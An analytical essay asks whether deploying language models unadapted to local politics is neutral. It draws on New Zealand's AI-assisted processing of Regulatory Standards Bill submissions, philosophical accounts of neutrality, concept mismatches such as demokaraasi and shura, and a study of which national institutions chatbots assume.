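# Language Models Left Unadapted to Local Political Norms: Neutral Default or Imposed Foreign Concepts?

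## The claim that leaving a model unadapted is not neutral

Large language models write and sort text using patterns learned from a very large body of earlier text, much of it in English or a few other widely used languages. Developers generally ship the same model to every country, even though countries differ in their political institutions and in how their citizens argue about them. Before a ministry or newspaper uses such a model in its political work, someone has to decide whether to adapt it to local politics. Some argue that leaving it unadapted is already a political choice, because the model has political assumptions built in. Others reply that adapting it is also a political choice, often made by whoever holds power locally.

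In November 2024 New Zealand's Minister for Regulation, David Seymour, asked the public for views on a proposed Regulatory Standards Bill, which would write principles of good lawmaking into statute and set up a board to check regulation against them. The Ministry for Regulation received 22,821 submissions, according to its *Summary of Submissions* (2025). A contractor, PublicVoice, used a language model to give each one a preliminary label of support, partial support, oppose or unclear. After staff checked some of the labels, the count was 20,108 against the bill, 76 wholly or partly for it and 2,637 unclear. To find out people's reasons, ministry staff read 939 submissions themselves, choosing the longest ones and those from organisations and from iwi and hapū (Māori tribes and the kin groups within them).

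About 65 per cent of submissions mentioned the Treaty of Waitangi, or te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. Some submitters objected that the bill would upset the balance between kāwanatanga, roughly the Crown's authority to govern, and tino rangatiratanga, the authority of Māori over their own lands and affairs. Someone who has followed New Zealand politics for a few years would recognise this kind of claim. A model trained mostly on text from elsewhere will label it whether or not it handles the claim properly.

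The ministry had the model classify submissions using written instructions, or prompts, which it released in July 2025 after an information request (Ministry for Regulation, 2025). One prompt assigns the model the role of an expert in New Zealand government consultations and classifies a person who writes only that regulation is fine and nothing needs to change as an opponent. Another lists seventeen situations that count as opposition, in addition to obvious ones such as asking for the bill's withdrawal. The seventeen include stating that the bill dishonours te Tiriti and supporting the submissions of Jane Kelsey or Jonathan Boston, two New Zealand academics. An unadapted model would probably not count support for those submissions as opposition.

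Even so, the prompt left some cases ambiguous. It classed a submission as opposed if it rejected "key components" of the bill and as unclear if it disagreed with "aspects" of it, but did not explain how to tell these apart. In such cases the label depended on the model's default behaviour, at least until a person checked it. A further release from the Ministry for Regulation (2025), published that August, describes the checking. Staff labelled 197 emails by hand, and the team refined the model until its labels closely matched theirs. Staff still agreed with the model's partial-support labels only about half the time and judged the rest of those emails unclear, so they coded every email with that label by hand.

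It is hard to say how foreign this model was, because the ministry, when asked which one it had used, pointed to an appendix that lists "fine-tuned language models" without naming any. A pilot with Hamilton City Council did use an American model. Xinyu Fu, a planning researcher at the University of Waikato, had OpenAI's ChatGPT extract stances, reasons and requests from public submissions. In RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions* (2025), Fu says such models are more consistent than tired or bored planners, but adds that AI "knows little about the local contexts and backgrounds". In the same article, Eddie Clark, who lectures in public law at Victoria University of Wellington, raises the more basic concern that routine AI analysis of submissions could undermine confidence in the democratic process. He would rather the government paid people to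 read the submissions.

Other governments do much the same. The UK Government Actuary's Department's *Half a million words analysed by AI* describes using ChatGPT to summarise the longest 50 or so of almost 120 consultation responses. The OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) covers an Australian consultation in which staff checked every AI output against the original submissions. According to Computer Weekly, the British transport department's report on its own consultation tool says a model may do worse on "socio-culturally specific language", meaning things like slang.

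### How a model is made, and where someone can change it

Developers build a model in two stages, starting with pretraining. They collect an enormous quantity of text, split it into pieces about the size of a short word, and have the model repeatedly predict the next piece. Training software compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct piece slightly more likely next time. If the text is full of parliaments with an official opposition, the model becomes more likely to produce sentences that assume there is one and less likely to produce sentences that assume some other arrangement, even though nobody wrote a rule that parliaments have an official opposition.

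After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it gets, which makes it a poor assistant. Developers fix this with post-training, in which they train the model further on examples of good answers (instruction tuning) and on ratings of competing answers, so that it favours the kind raters prefer (preference optimisation). Many developers also train the model to follow written rules, including rules on contested politics. The people who write the examples and rules and rate the answers have their own sense of what a fair or polite answer about politics looks like.

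An organisation then deploys the model, usually with standing instructions, as the New Zealand ministry did. It may also add retrieval, a search step that fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

Adaptation means any deliberate change made for a place, and it can happen at each of these points. Instructions take the least work. A ministry can write them in an afternoon, though testing them takes longer. Retrieval takes more work because someone has to assemble the documents, which in New Zealand might include both language versions of the Treaty and the court rulings that interpret it. Further training needs local examples or local raters. The most expensive options for a country are changing the mix of text in pretraining or paying for a separate model.

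An unadapted model is the version its developer ships worldwide, used in a country without any changes for that country's politics. It relies entirely on its default behavior, which is what it does when nobody has specified a country, a culture or a point of view. An adapted model still uses that default for anything the adaptation doesn't cover, as happened with those "key components" and "aspects".

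Engineers cannot decide by measurement alone how a model should be set up. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, analysed 63 United Nations documents using a model in four ways and found no technical criterion for choosing among them. They call the choice a governance decision that trades speed and cost against depth and oversight. They compared methods of reading documents rather than versions of a model for different countries, but a ministry considering how far to adapt a model faces the same kind of decision.

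### Zaghouani's claim

*Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (Zaghouani, May 2026) argues that nobody should trust a model with political communication across different countries unless someone has adapted it to them. Wajdi Zaghouani, who works at Northwestern University in Qatar and has co-written studies on labelling stance and hate speech in several Arabic dialects, writes that failing to adapt a model "is not a neutral baseline". He argues that when an organisation takes a system trained mainly on dominant-language sources into a different political setting, it implicitly imposes outside ontologies and discourse norms there. He therefore describes the choice as one "between explicit, documented adaptation and implicit normative default".

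Discourse norms are a community's conventions for arguing, criticising, showing respect and giving evidence in politics. A political ontology is the set of institutions, actors, rights and authorities that people assume exist when they speak about politics in a particular way, including how these relate to one another. The phrases "the government and the opposition" and "the Crown and its Treaty partner" both involve such assumptions.

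Zaghouani's paper is conceptual. It draws on political science and linguistics to propose a scheme for evaluating models, and sketches how the scheme might apply to Swiss political comments in three languages. Zaghouani acknowledges in the limitations section that the paper does not test any deployed system, so his account of how models go wrong rests on reasoning and other people's findings.

The paper separates three levels at which someone might adapt a model. The shallowest is translation, which puts a statement into another language and keeps its literal meaning. In the New Zealand consultation, the Department of Internal Affairs translated submissions written in te reo Māori, the Māori language. Zaghouani thinks language models are usually very good at translation.

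Discourse-level adaptation deals with genre, rhetoric and indirectness. Suppose someone had emailed the ministry to thank the minister for finally standing up for the poor neglected corporations. A New Zealander would read the email as opposition, but a model that took it literally would read it as support. Zaghouani lists this kind of mistake, irony read as endorsement, among the ways that models fail, though he grants that they can sometimes mimic local styles of argument.

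The deepest level is ontology, where the concepts may not match. Zaghouani cites the political scientist Frederic Schaffer, who did fieldwork among Wolof speakers in Senegal. Their word *demokaraasi* looks like "democracy", but Schaffer found that in its meaning, collective security and community solidarity come before individual choice among competing candidates. A model that treats the two words as equivalent gets the speaker's claim wrong, even though the dictionary translation is correct. Zaghouani calls this concept collapse. Something similar could happen with tino rangatiratanga. A model could produce the reasonable translation "self-determination" and still treat the submission as a request for consultation from one more interest group, when the submitter was making a claim about who holds authority.

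Zaghouani thinks models are far less reliable at this level than at the others, because training text rarely explains how one society's concepts map onto another's. He also thinks the stakes are highest at this level, because a model's ontology determines what it treats as political evidence and what it presents as a normal political order.

### The argument in steps

Zaghouani gets from the model to the choice in two sentences. Spelled out, they contain four premises:

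1. An unadapted model carries particular political norms. Its default favours some ways of arguing, and some pictures of how politics is organised, over others.
2. Those norms come from outside the country where people are using the model.
3. Using the model there imposes those norms on people.
4. The only alternative to this implicit default is explicit adaptation.

Conclusion: leaving a model unadapted is not neutral, and whoever uses it must either adapt it openly or impose outside norms without saying so.

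The premises are separate, and a person can accept one but doubt the next. Researchers can test whether a model carries norms by examining its behaviour, but that does not settle whether those norms are foreign. New Zealand inherited its parliament from Britain, so an Auckland lawyer might find an English-trained model's default entirely familiar, while a hapū arguing from tino rangatiratanga might not.

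"Imposes" is stronger still, because it describes what happens to people rather than what is in the model. It suggests that they did not choose the norms and cannot easily avoid them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a bill can close the window and read a newspaper, but the people who wrote to the Ministry for Regulation had no say in which model sorted their letters.

Zaghouani also needs the claim that explicit adaptation is the only alternative to the default. Without it, showing that the default is slanted would not show that anyone should adapt the model. A ministry might, for instance, leave the model unchanged and publish what it knows about the slant.

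The main reply to these arguments is that adaptation also embeds choices. Someone has to pick the texts, recruit the raters and write the rules, and in many countries that will be the government or people acceptable to it. A model advertised as local may then carry the norms of the people in charge and seem more authoritative than a foreign default would.

Zaghouani grants part of this, saying that adaptation is not "normatively neutral" and that it needs legal and ethical limits. The New Zealand case shows how ordinary the problem can be, since the ministry whose minister had proposed the bill also wrote the rules for deciding who opposed it. Those rules seem to count opposition generously, but the ministry still set them. Local authorship also doesn't guarantee that every local group takes part in the work. When asked about the separate AI guidance it writes for regulators, the Ministry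 for Regulation (2026) answered that no specific Māori expertise had gone into developing or reviewing it.

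## What neutrality could mean for a default

Whether Zaghouani is right that an unadapted model is not neutral depends on what "neutral" means. Political philosophers have debated this since the 1970s, mostly when asking whether a state may favour some of its citizens' ideas about how to live over others. They have distinguished several meanings, and a model can be neutral in one sense but far from neutral in another.

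The least demanding kind of neutrality is neutrality of aim, which means not intending to favour a side. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls described it as a state doing nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine", meaning a person's overall view of life and of right and wrong. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) starts from this definition in its discussion of language models. Rawls thought his own theory was neutral in its aims, but that no constitution could be neutral in its effects, because institutions always help some ways of life gain followers and cause others to lose them.

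Neutrality of effect is the stricter demand that no side ends up better off. Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, uses a similar idea in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) quotes at length. In Raz's main sense, someone who can affect the fortunes of two parties is neutral only if they help or hinder both equally, and do so because the effect is equal. Raz uses the term "by-product neutrality" for cases where the effects are equal whatever the person's reasons. A developer that has never thought about a country's politics could achieve only this second kind of neutrality there, and only by chance.

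Neutrality of treatment means applying the same rule to all sides. The political theorist Alan Patten proposed it in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) because he thought neutrality of intention and neutrality of effect gave wrong answers. Suppose legislators establish a church whose teachings they don't believe, because they expect citizens to respect a state that stands close to the majority religion. They don't intend to favour any faith, yet most people would call an official church a clear case of taking sides. Judging by effects is too strict, since hardly any policy passes. Basic freedoms, for example, make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to keep their members, and liberals don't think anyone owes those ways of life compensation.

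Patten looks instead at what the state hands out. If a local authority opens a field to any team that signs up, and many people want to play softball but too few want cricket for a proper game, the cricketers get almost nothing out of the policy. The authority has still given them the same rights as everyone else. A tax of 15 per cent on the goods one way of life requires and 25 per cent on a rival's is unequal treatment, even if the difference never changes how anyone lives.

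### May people criticise the king?

In Thailand, insulting the king carries three to fifteen years in prison. A user there might ask a chatbot built on an unadapted model whether people should be free to criticise him. The chatbot might reply that opinions differ, give arguments for and against, and offer to help write an essay on either side.

The developer's aim was probably neutral, since it wrote a general rule about contested topics and had no plans for the Thai monarchy. But Patten separates a policy's aim from its justification, and the developer's justification is less clearly neutral. A state breaks neutrality of justification when its basic reason for a policy is a judgement about the value of some way of life. A developer that wrote its rule to avoid complaints would meet this standard, but it would fail if it wrote the rule because it believed societies are better when people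 argue openly about their rulers, even if it never meant to help Thai reformers.

Whether a model treats both sides equally depends on how one describes the rule it follows. It can give the royalist and the reformer essays of the same length and quality, just as both teams could sign up for the field. If it attached a warning about prison only to the reformer's essay, that would resemble the higher tax rate, whether or not the warning put anyone off. The warning might still be a good idea. A devout royalist has a deeper complaint. He doesn't regard the king as just another public figure whose conduct people may judge, so a rule of giving both sides on public figures puts him at a disadvantage before either essay is written. Patten grants that his idea only works where one can measure what each side receives without counting results. A philanthropist who gives two projects the same sum has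 such a measure, but it is much less obvious what would count as giving a king's admirers and his critics the same amount.

The model looks least neutral when judged by its effects. Royalists can already find their case in schoolbooks and on television, so another essay does little for them, while the critic gets one that is hard to find elsewhere. But a critic who publishes the essay may go to prison, and it may not change anyone's mind. Patten's definition of neutral effects includes the phrase "relative to an appropriate baseline". Whether the model helps the critics depends on whether that baseline is Thailand with no chatbot, Thailand with a chatbot that follows Thai law, or a Thailand where anyone could publish anything.

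A model can also be neutral in effect but not in aim. A developer could build one to spread republican ideas, yet attract so few Thai users that it neither helped nor hurt either side.

### Why doing nothing can still take a side

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka gave a well-known argument against neutrality by inaction. He criticized "benign neglect", the idea that a state should treat culture as many liberals want it to treat religion, leaving it to private life and supporting none. This idea is hard to apply to language, because a state can do without an official church but has to run its courts and schools in some language.

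In *Language Rights and Political Theory* (2003), Patten and Kymlicka explain why a state cannot avoid choosing which languages to use. The United States had no official language when they wrote, but its officials still had to work in some language. If each office chose its own, air traffic controllers might not understand one another and defendants might not understand the charges against them. The country wasn't impartial about languages either. Patten and Kymlicka note that it offered statehood to Hawaii and to territories in the south-west only once English speakers were a majority there. They think benign neglect, in which the state leaves languages alone, still makes sense for the languages people use in private, because there the state can stay out.

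The chatbot in Thailand has a similar problem because Thai has a special vocabulary for talking about royalty. A model answering in Thai either uses this vocabulary, which shows deference, or leaves it out, which many readers will take as disrespect.

*Against Nationalism* (1996) defends a version of benign neglect, and *Culture and Equality* (2001), by the British political philosopher Brian Barry, is the best-known case for giving everybody the same rules. Barry argued that a law with a good public purpose does not become unfair because it weighs more heavily on some people's convictions than on others'. For example, a law requiring motorcycle helmets keeps a Sikh who wears a turban off motorcycles. Barry thought such a law should hold for everyone if the reasons for it are strong enough, and that otherwise the state should usually repeal it rather than grant exemptions. A developer that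 agreed with Barry could ship one set of political rules worldwide and tell the royalist that his discomfort is his own responsibility. It would still have to show that the rules serve a good purpose, because applying them everywhere would not be enough to justify them.

Patten thinks Barry was wrong that neutrality counts against special accommodations, and that Kymlicka was wrong that it makes no sense where culture is concerned. A town that builds a skateboard park helps skateboarders, but it can also build a swimming pool and squash courts for other people. A state can likewise offer schools and courts in several languages. An earlier article, *Political Theory and Language Policy* (Patten, 2001), treats equal public services in each of a country's languages as the right starting point, from which a government needs good reasons to depart. No state provides equal services in every language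 spoken on its territory, so some preference remains, but a state that has to provide services can provide them for more than one group.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, used a labour law case to examine whether inaction is neutral. New York's Bakeshop Act of 1895 barred bakery employees from working more than ten hours a day or sixty a week. As Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts, the Supreme Court struck down the limit five to four in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), holding that it violated liberty of contract. Sunstein argued in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987) that the judges had treated the existing distribution of wealth and bargaining power as natural, so leaving it alone looked neutral to them and changing it looked partisan. But public officials had made the property and contract law that helped produce that distribution, so on this view leaving the bakers to bargain for themselves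 was also a policy.

Sunstein's history of *Lochner* may be wrong. *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein, 2003) challenges the claims that judges of the period took the common law to be part of nature and set out to protect the existing distribution of wealth. It also disputes that the Court later abandoned *Lochner* because it realised it had mistaken inaction for a neutral baseline. If Bernstein is right, Sunstein picked a poor example, but the logical point doesn't depend on it, since an arrangement can come first and still favour someone.

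Sunstein later wrote about defaults with the economist Richard Thaler in *Nudge* (2008). They describe a school cafeteria where someone has to put the food in some order, and the order affects what the children take. Pension plans raise the same problem, because an employee who ignores the enrolment form ends up either in the plan or out of it. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that people who design choices can't avoid influencing them, and may as well do so for the chooser's benefit, as long as choosing differently stays easy.

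Even if influence is unavoidable, steering may not be. A cook who puts dishes out in the order they leave the oven affects what children eat without trying to get them to eat anything. The cafeteria example shows that equal effects are hard to get, but it doesn't rule out neutrality of aim. Designers can also sometimes force a choice, for instance by returning any form with an empty box. That works less well for political questions, because a chatbot that made users pick a political tradition before it answered would need a list of traditions, and somebody at the company would have to write it.

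### From a state to a company's product

Apart from the cafeteria, all of this is about governments, and it isn't obvious that a company owes anyone neutrality. Fisher and colleagues assert in one sentence that the principles about whether neutrality is possible and desirable also apply to private AI developers. The principles about possibility carry over easily enough, but those about desirability are harder to apply to companies because the best arguments for state neutrality rely on the state's power to tax and compel.

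Patten argues for neutrality with the example of a town where some residents want an expensive lacrosse ground built out of general taxes, while the town plans nothing comparable for anyone else. Residents who don't care about lacrosse would have to help pay for it and would have less to spend on what they do care about. Patten says they would lose a fair opportunity for self-determination. A chatbot company doesn't tax anyone, and Patten himself says that this reason for neutrality does not apply in the same way to private individuals. A company selling a product looks more like an individual here than like a town council. People also tolerate partisan newspapers, at least when the papers are open about their partisanship.

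The position changes when a government is the one using the model. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation owed the people who wrote to it equal treatment no matter which company supplied the software, and it couldn't pass that duty on to the supplier. How much neutrality people can demand of an unadapted model therefore depends a good deal on who is using it and for what. (Whether a developer that merely fails to adapt its model has done anything to anyone is a separate question.)

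Kymlicka's argument is also somewhat weaker for models than for states because a model can easily change language and viewpoint. A state has to leave some languages out of its courts and schools because each one it adds costs money. A model can answer one person in te reo Māori and the next in English, and it can set out both the Crown's reading of the Treaty and a hapū's. Switching costs almost nothing if the model does both well. Its developer therefore faces Kymlicka's forced choice mainly when the user hasn't specified a language or viewpoint. A company can also stay out of a country altogether, while the Thai state must have some policy on the Thai monarchy.

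Sunstein's argument may apply better to language models than to the common law. The common law grew over centuries and no one person wrote it, so judges had some excuse for taking it as given. A model's default is recent, and people were paid to choose the text and write the guidelines that produced it, so it would be odd to call it the natural starting point.

Thaler and Sunstein's comparison is nearly literal, since a model's default is a product setting. But a pension manager knows what happens to an employee who leaves the form blank, while a developer may never have asked its model about the Thai king. In that case, the developer chose the model's answer only in a very weak sense, and can reasonably plead ignorance if accused of aiming for it. This defence gets weaker once the company is selling the model in Thailand and could find out by typing in the question.

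### Neutrality in degrees

Iwasa takes the case against neutrality furthest. In Iwasa's example, a state supplies one measurable good to two citizens, who want it in amounts of –4 and 6. If the state supplies 1, it misses each of them by five. But if a third citizen wants exactly 1, supplying 1 favours that citizen, and no other amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa concludes that with millions of citizens who want many different things, the chance that a neutral amount exists is almost zero.

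That seems right for perfect neutrality, measured this way, but some amounts are still more partial than others. If the state supplies 1, it misses the three citizens by 5, 5 and 0. If it supplies 6, it misses them by 10, 0 and 5, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served person doubles. Pointing out that 1 isn't perfectly neutral either would therefore not satisfy someone who objected to a supply of 6.

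Iwasa adds that the state could approximate neutrality by supplying an absurd amount that nobody wants, such as 1,000. It would then miss everyone's preference by about a thousand, and the misses would be nearly equal in proportion, though they would still differ by 10. A chatbot that refuses to discuss politics at all is neutral in much the same way.

People on both sides of the argument about adaptation can benefit from treating "no option is perfectly neutral" as if it meant "every option is equally partial". A government that wants its own line in the model can say that no model is neutral anyway. A developer that doesn't want to pay for local versions can say that those would be biased too. Both arguments work only if the options are equally partial, which doesn't follow from the impossibility of perfect neutrality. Raz, quoted by Fisher and colleagues, wrote that "one can deviate from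 complete neutrality to a greater or lesser extent". If so, one has to compare how far the options deviate before saying which is better. Fisher and colleagues build on Raz's remark by looking for ways to approximate neutrality.

Iwasa, however, reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality between its citizens' ideas of the good life. This is compatible with the earlier claim because of what Raz's state has to be neutral about. Raz calls neutrality comprehensive when it covers everything relevant to a conflict, and narrow when it covers only what the parties wouldn't want if there were no conflict. A country that sells weapons to one side in a war violates both kinds, while one that keeps selling food to one side violates only the comprehensive kind. Citizens' disagreement about how to live covers all of life, so nearly everything a state does is relevant to it, and the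 state might well not come close to neutrality.

A chatbot answering questions about the king has a much smaller job, and one can count how often it agrees to write the royalist's essay and the critic's, and how often it attaches warnings to each. Iwasa thinks that even narrow neutrality is almost impossible to achieve, but the argument is again about achieving it fully.

A more serious worry is the claim that every judgement of neutrality depends on a baseline, and that there are no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another. Raz discusses this claim in a passage that Iwasa also draws on. If it were always true, a model could be more neutral than its rival on one baseline and less neutral on another, so comparing their degrees of neutrality would settle very little. Raz's example is Uruguay, which had no dealings with Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war. Suppose Uruguay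 could have supplied something useful to both countries that only one of them lacked. If the baseline is the help it could have given, Uruguay hindered that country by staying out. On the ordinary understanding, Uruguay stayed neutral, and would have stopped being neutral if it had started selling militarily useful goods during the war.

The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski answered that the parties' rational expectations set the baseline, and neither side had been counting on Uruguay. Iwasa replies that expectations vary with people's assumptions. This is surely true of chatbots, since one Thai user expects something like a foreign encyclopedia and another expects the manners of a Thai official.

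The baseline problem mostly affects neutrality of effect, though. To judge neutrality of treatment, one compares what two sides get from the same model, and doesn't have to decide what the country would have been like without it. A model that writes nine out of ten requested royalist essays and two out of ten critical ones treats the sides less equally than a model that writes nine of each.

Even if neutrality is a matter of degree, it isn't always possible to say which of two options is more neutral. One model may treat people more equally while another leaves the sides more evenly matched, and then someone has to decide which kind of neutrality the job requires. A ministry sorting submissions fairly clearly needs the first kind, because it should label supporters and opponents with equal care but should not even up their numbers.

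### The same test for an adapted model

By these arguments, an adapted model is no more neutral than the default. Suppose the Thai government commissions a version that helps people praise the king and refuses to help them criticise him. That version is not neutral in its treatment of users, and presumably not in its aim. If a foreign company made the same change only to keep its local staff out of prison, its aim would be neutral, like that of the legislators who set up a church to make the state more respected, but it would treat users just as unequally.

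A model with a milder adaptation might refuse to discuss the monarchy at all, even to praise it. This would treat both sides the same, but silence tends to help whichever side is already ahead. Raz used a story from the philosopher Alan Montefiore in which two quarrelling children appeal to their father. The older, stronger child wins whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. Raz argues that the father can be neutral and still be unfair to the younger child. A developer could have good reasons to help the weaker side, but it would have to defend that choice as fair and could no longer claim to be neutral.

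Sunstein's baseline argument applies fully to adaptation, because adapting a model to local norms can easily mean adapting it to whatever the law and officials currently accept. In 1976, military leaders who had just taken power in a coup raised Thailand's penalty for insulting the king to its present level. An engineer who builds that law into a model as simply the way Thai people talk about their king makes the mistake Sunstein attributed to the *Lochner* judges, but with a local status quo.

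Patten's test isn't neutral either. He derives neutrality of treatment from the liberal value of self-determination, and he admits that relying on this value means taking a side. On his account, a state therefore owes no neutrality to people whose way of life requires denying self-determination to others. The royalist can ask for an essay as good as the critic's, but he can't ask for the critic to get nothing. If his idea of respect requires silence about the king's faults, he will regard the test as another foreign norm. Patten's answer is that he never claimed to judge from a neutral standpoint. He also treats neutrality as a strong reason that other reasons can sometimes outweigh, and keeping a user out of prison could be one of them.

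## Political ontologies and how a model can import one

A model can treat the sides of a dispute equally only if it identifies them correctly. Suppose someone asks for a summary of a debate in the Swiss parliament, and the model gives equal space to the government's case and the opposition's case. Switzerland's largest parties sit together in its seven-member government and often campaign against that government's proposals. A Social Democrat who attacks a bill would appear under "opposition", although her party has ministers. The summary could quote everyone accurately in an even tone and still be wrong about the Swiss parliament, which isn't divided into a governing side and an opposition.

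This is a mistake about political ontology. If the model had written that the Swiss government has nine members, one correction would fix the error. If it had called power-sharing undemocratic, that would be an opinion, and a reader could look for a different one. The division into government and opposition is harder to spot because people can disagree about everything else and still accept the division. Anyone who answers "Did the opposition win the vote?" with a yes or a no has accepted that there is an opposition.

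A model assumes an ontology in this sense if its answers keep relying on the same institutions and roles when the question leaves them open, whether or not the model has beliefs. Asking a model for its views on tax or immigration will mostly miss the problem, because such questions already specify the institutions.

### Demokaraasi and shura

The Wolof word *demokaraasi*, Zaghouani's main example, comes from the French *démocratie*. Senegal has held elections since the middle of the nineteenth century, so its people have had a long time to decide what the word means. For *Democracy in Translation* (1998), Schaffer interviewed twenty party leaders and more than a hundred other people there, most of whom spoke no French, according to Doorenspleet's review, *Boekbespreking van* (1999). He asked them whether Senegal had demokaraasi, whether it was a good thing, and whether any country lacked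 it.

People used *demokaraasi* for elections and competing parties. The leaders also used it for bringing opinions into harmony, which takes more than counting votes, and ordinary speakers also used it for solidarity and fairness. One person told Schaffer that Senegal had *demokaraasi* because everybody agreed and was content. In Garškaitė's interview with him, *Democracy (and Science) in Translation* (2020), Schaffer recalls that several people compared *demokaraasi* to a mother of twins. A proverb says she should lie on her back so that both babies have an equal chance to feed. On this understanding, a government that shares things out fairly has *demokaraasi*, however it makes its decisions.

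Many of the people Schaffer met also saw voting less as a way to choose leaders than as a way to strengthen ties they might need in a crisis. Some voted in return for a grain silo or an irrigation system and thought this perfectly moral.

A villager might write to a radio station that there is no demokaraasi in her district because the next village got the silo. A model that reads the word as "democracy" could label her letter as confused or as a complaint about rigged elections, when she is complaining that the government favored one village over another. The same model might take the contented man for a supporter of multiparty competition, when he was pleased that there was so little competition.

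Doorenspleet thinks Schaffer exaggerates the differences. Both words cover elections, voting and parties, and people also trade votes for goods in Thailand and Mexico. Schaffer also compared ordinary Senegalese speakers with American political scientists, and ordinary Americans might mention economic welfare too if asked about democracy. This seems a fair objection to the idea that Wolof speakers live in a separate political world, but the villager's letter would still get the wrong label.

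The Arabic word *shura* is usually translated as "consultation". The Quran praises believers who settle their affairs by shura and tells the Prophet to consult his followers, so a Muslim who accuses a ruler of ignoring shura may be accusing him of failing in a religious duty. Western democratic theorists use "deliberation" to mean roughly that citizens give one another reasons before deciding. Zaghouani says that deliberation lacks the religious and communal authority of shura, and predicts that a model trained to detect stances in English parliamentary debates would often misread arguments based on shura.

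This could happen in at least two ways. The model might keep the complaint about procedure and drop the scripture as decoration, although the scripture was the reason for the complaint. Or it might classify all of it as religion and leave it out of a summary of political views.

### Sartori's ladder

Political scientists made a similar mistake long before language models existed. In "Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics" (1970), Giovanni Sartori complained that his colleagues were applying terms developed for Western countries to places where the terms didn't fit. He called this conceptual stretching, and Zaghouani compares concept collapse to it.

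Sartori explained the mistake with two terms from logic. A concept's intension is the list of properties something must have for the concept to apply, and its extension is the set of things it applies to. Fewer things generally qualify as the list gets longer. Sartori pictured a ladder of abstraction, where dropping properties moves a concept up and adding them moves it down.

Suppose "deliberation" has three properties: people discuss a matter before anyone decides it, every citizen has an equal chance of taking part, and the reasons they give don't depend on one religion. An Irish citizens' assembly, whose members are ordinary people chosen by lot, has all three. Saudi Arabia's Shura Council, whose members the king appoints, has the first but not the second, and probably not the third. A scholar who wants one term for both bodies can climb the ladder by dropping the last two properties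 and calling what is left "consultation before a decision". The new term covers more cases but gives less information about each. To describe the Saudi council properly, she would then climb down by a different route, adding properties such as "the ruler picks the members".

Stretching a concept means applying its word to a new case without dropping any of the properties the word already implies. If a writer calls the Saudi council a deliberative body without further explanation, her readers will assume that ordinary citizens could have sat on it.

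A model can also err by using too general a term, for instance by translating shura as "discussion". That loses much of the meaning but adds nothing false, so it is usually the safer error. But it is hard to tell which error a model has made, because it has no written definition of "democracy" for others to check, as a scholar might publish. People have to infer from its answers which properties it has carried over.

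### Which country's institutions does a chatbot assume?

It is easier to check which country's institutions an answer relies on than which meaning of "democracy" it uses. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, checked for institutions with 60 prompts that named no country. The prompts were short phrases, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", about taxes, labour law, courts, health care and other public matters.

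The two researchers gave each of the 60 phrases to seven models in English and in Chinese. Four models came from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). They ran every prompt with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. This produced 2,520 answers (60 phrases × 7 models × 2 languages × 3 instruction conditions).

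A bilingual annotator labelled every answer by hand without seeing which model had written it. For example, an answer that explained income tax through the American tax authority counted as "US", and one that compared two countries counted as "several". A second person relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the first on 125. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement.

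When the models had to give one answer, they used a US framework for 74.5 per cent of the English prompts and a Chinese framework for 53.3 per cent of the Chinese ones. Without that requirement, they used a single country's framework less often. The table gives the percentages for the strictest setting and for the setting with no added instruction.

| Setting | Developers | Prompt language | US | China | Another country | Several | Generic |
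|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | American | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| No added instruction | American | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| No added instruction | Chinese | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| No added instruction | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| One answer only | American | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
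| One answer only | American | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| One answer only | Chinese | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| One answer only | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

Wang and Suresh measure the effect of language as a gap between two shares. For the Chinese framework, the gap is its share of answers to Chinese prompts minus its share of answers to English prompts. For the Chinese-built models with no added instruction, that is 61.7 − 7.8 = 53.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval 42.2 to 66.1). The gaps ran in the same direction for all seven models in all three settings.

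The developer's nationality mattered much less than one might expect. When asked in English for a single answer, the Chinese-built models described American institutions 81.1 per cent of the time and Chinese ones 0.6 per cent of the time (one answer in 180). When asked in Chinese, the American-built models never chose the United States.

This can easily go wrong for someone who speaks Chinese but doesn't live in China. A nurse in Auckland who finds Chinese easier might type a phrase about overtime and get a fluent account of mainland Chinese labour law, when she needed New Zealand's. If she switches to English, she may get American law instead. (Whether a chatbot should simply ask her where she lives is a separate matter.)

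Wang and Suresh note that they covered two languages and didn't study whether real users notice or follow the wrong rules. A person asking for help would normally write more than a phrase, and might well mention where they are. The researchers also can't separate the effect of language from the effects of translated wording or of hidden instructions that companies may add.

The wording of the prompts could affect the results quite a bit. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly don't write, so a human reader would also think of the mainland first. The prompt on administrative appeals contains *xingzheng fuyi*, the name of a specific procedure in mainland law. The models also weren't their developers' strongest by late 2026, though it's hard to say in which direction that would affect the results.

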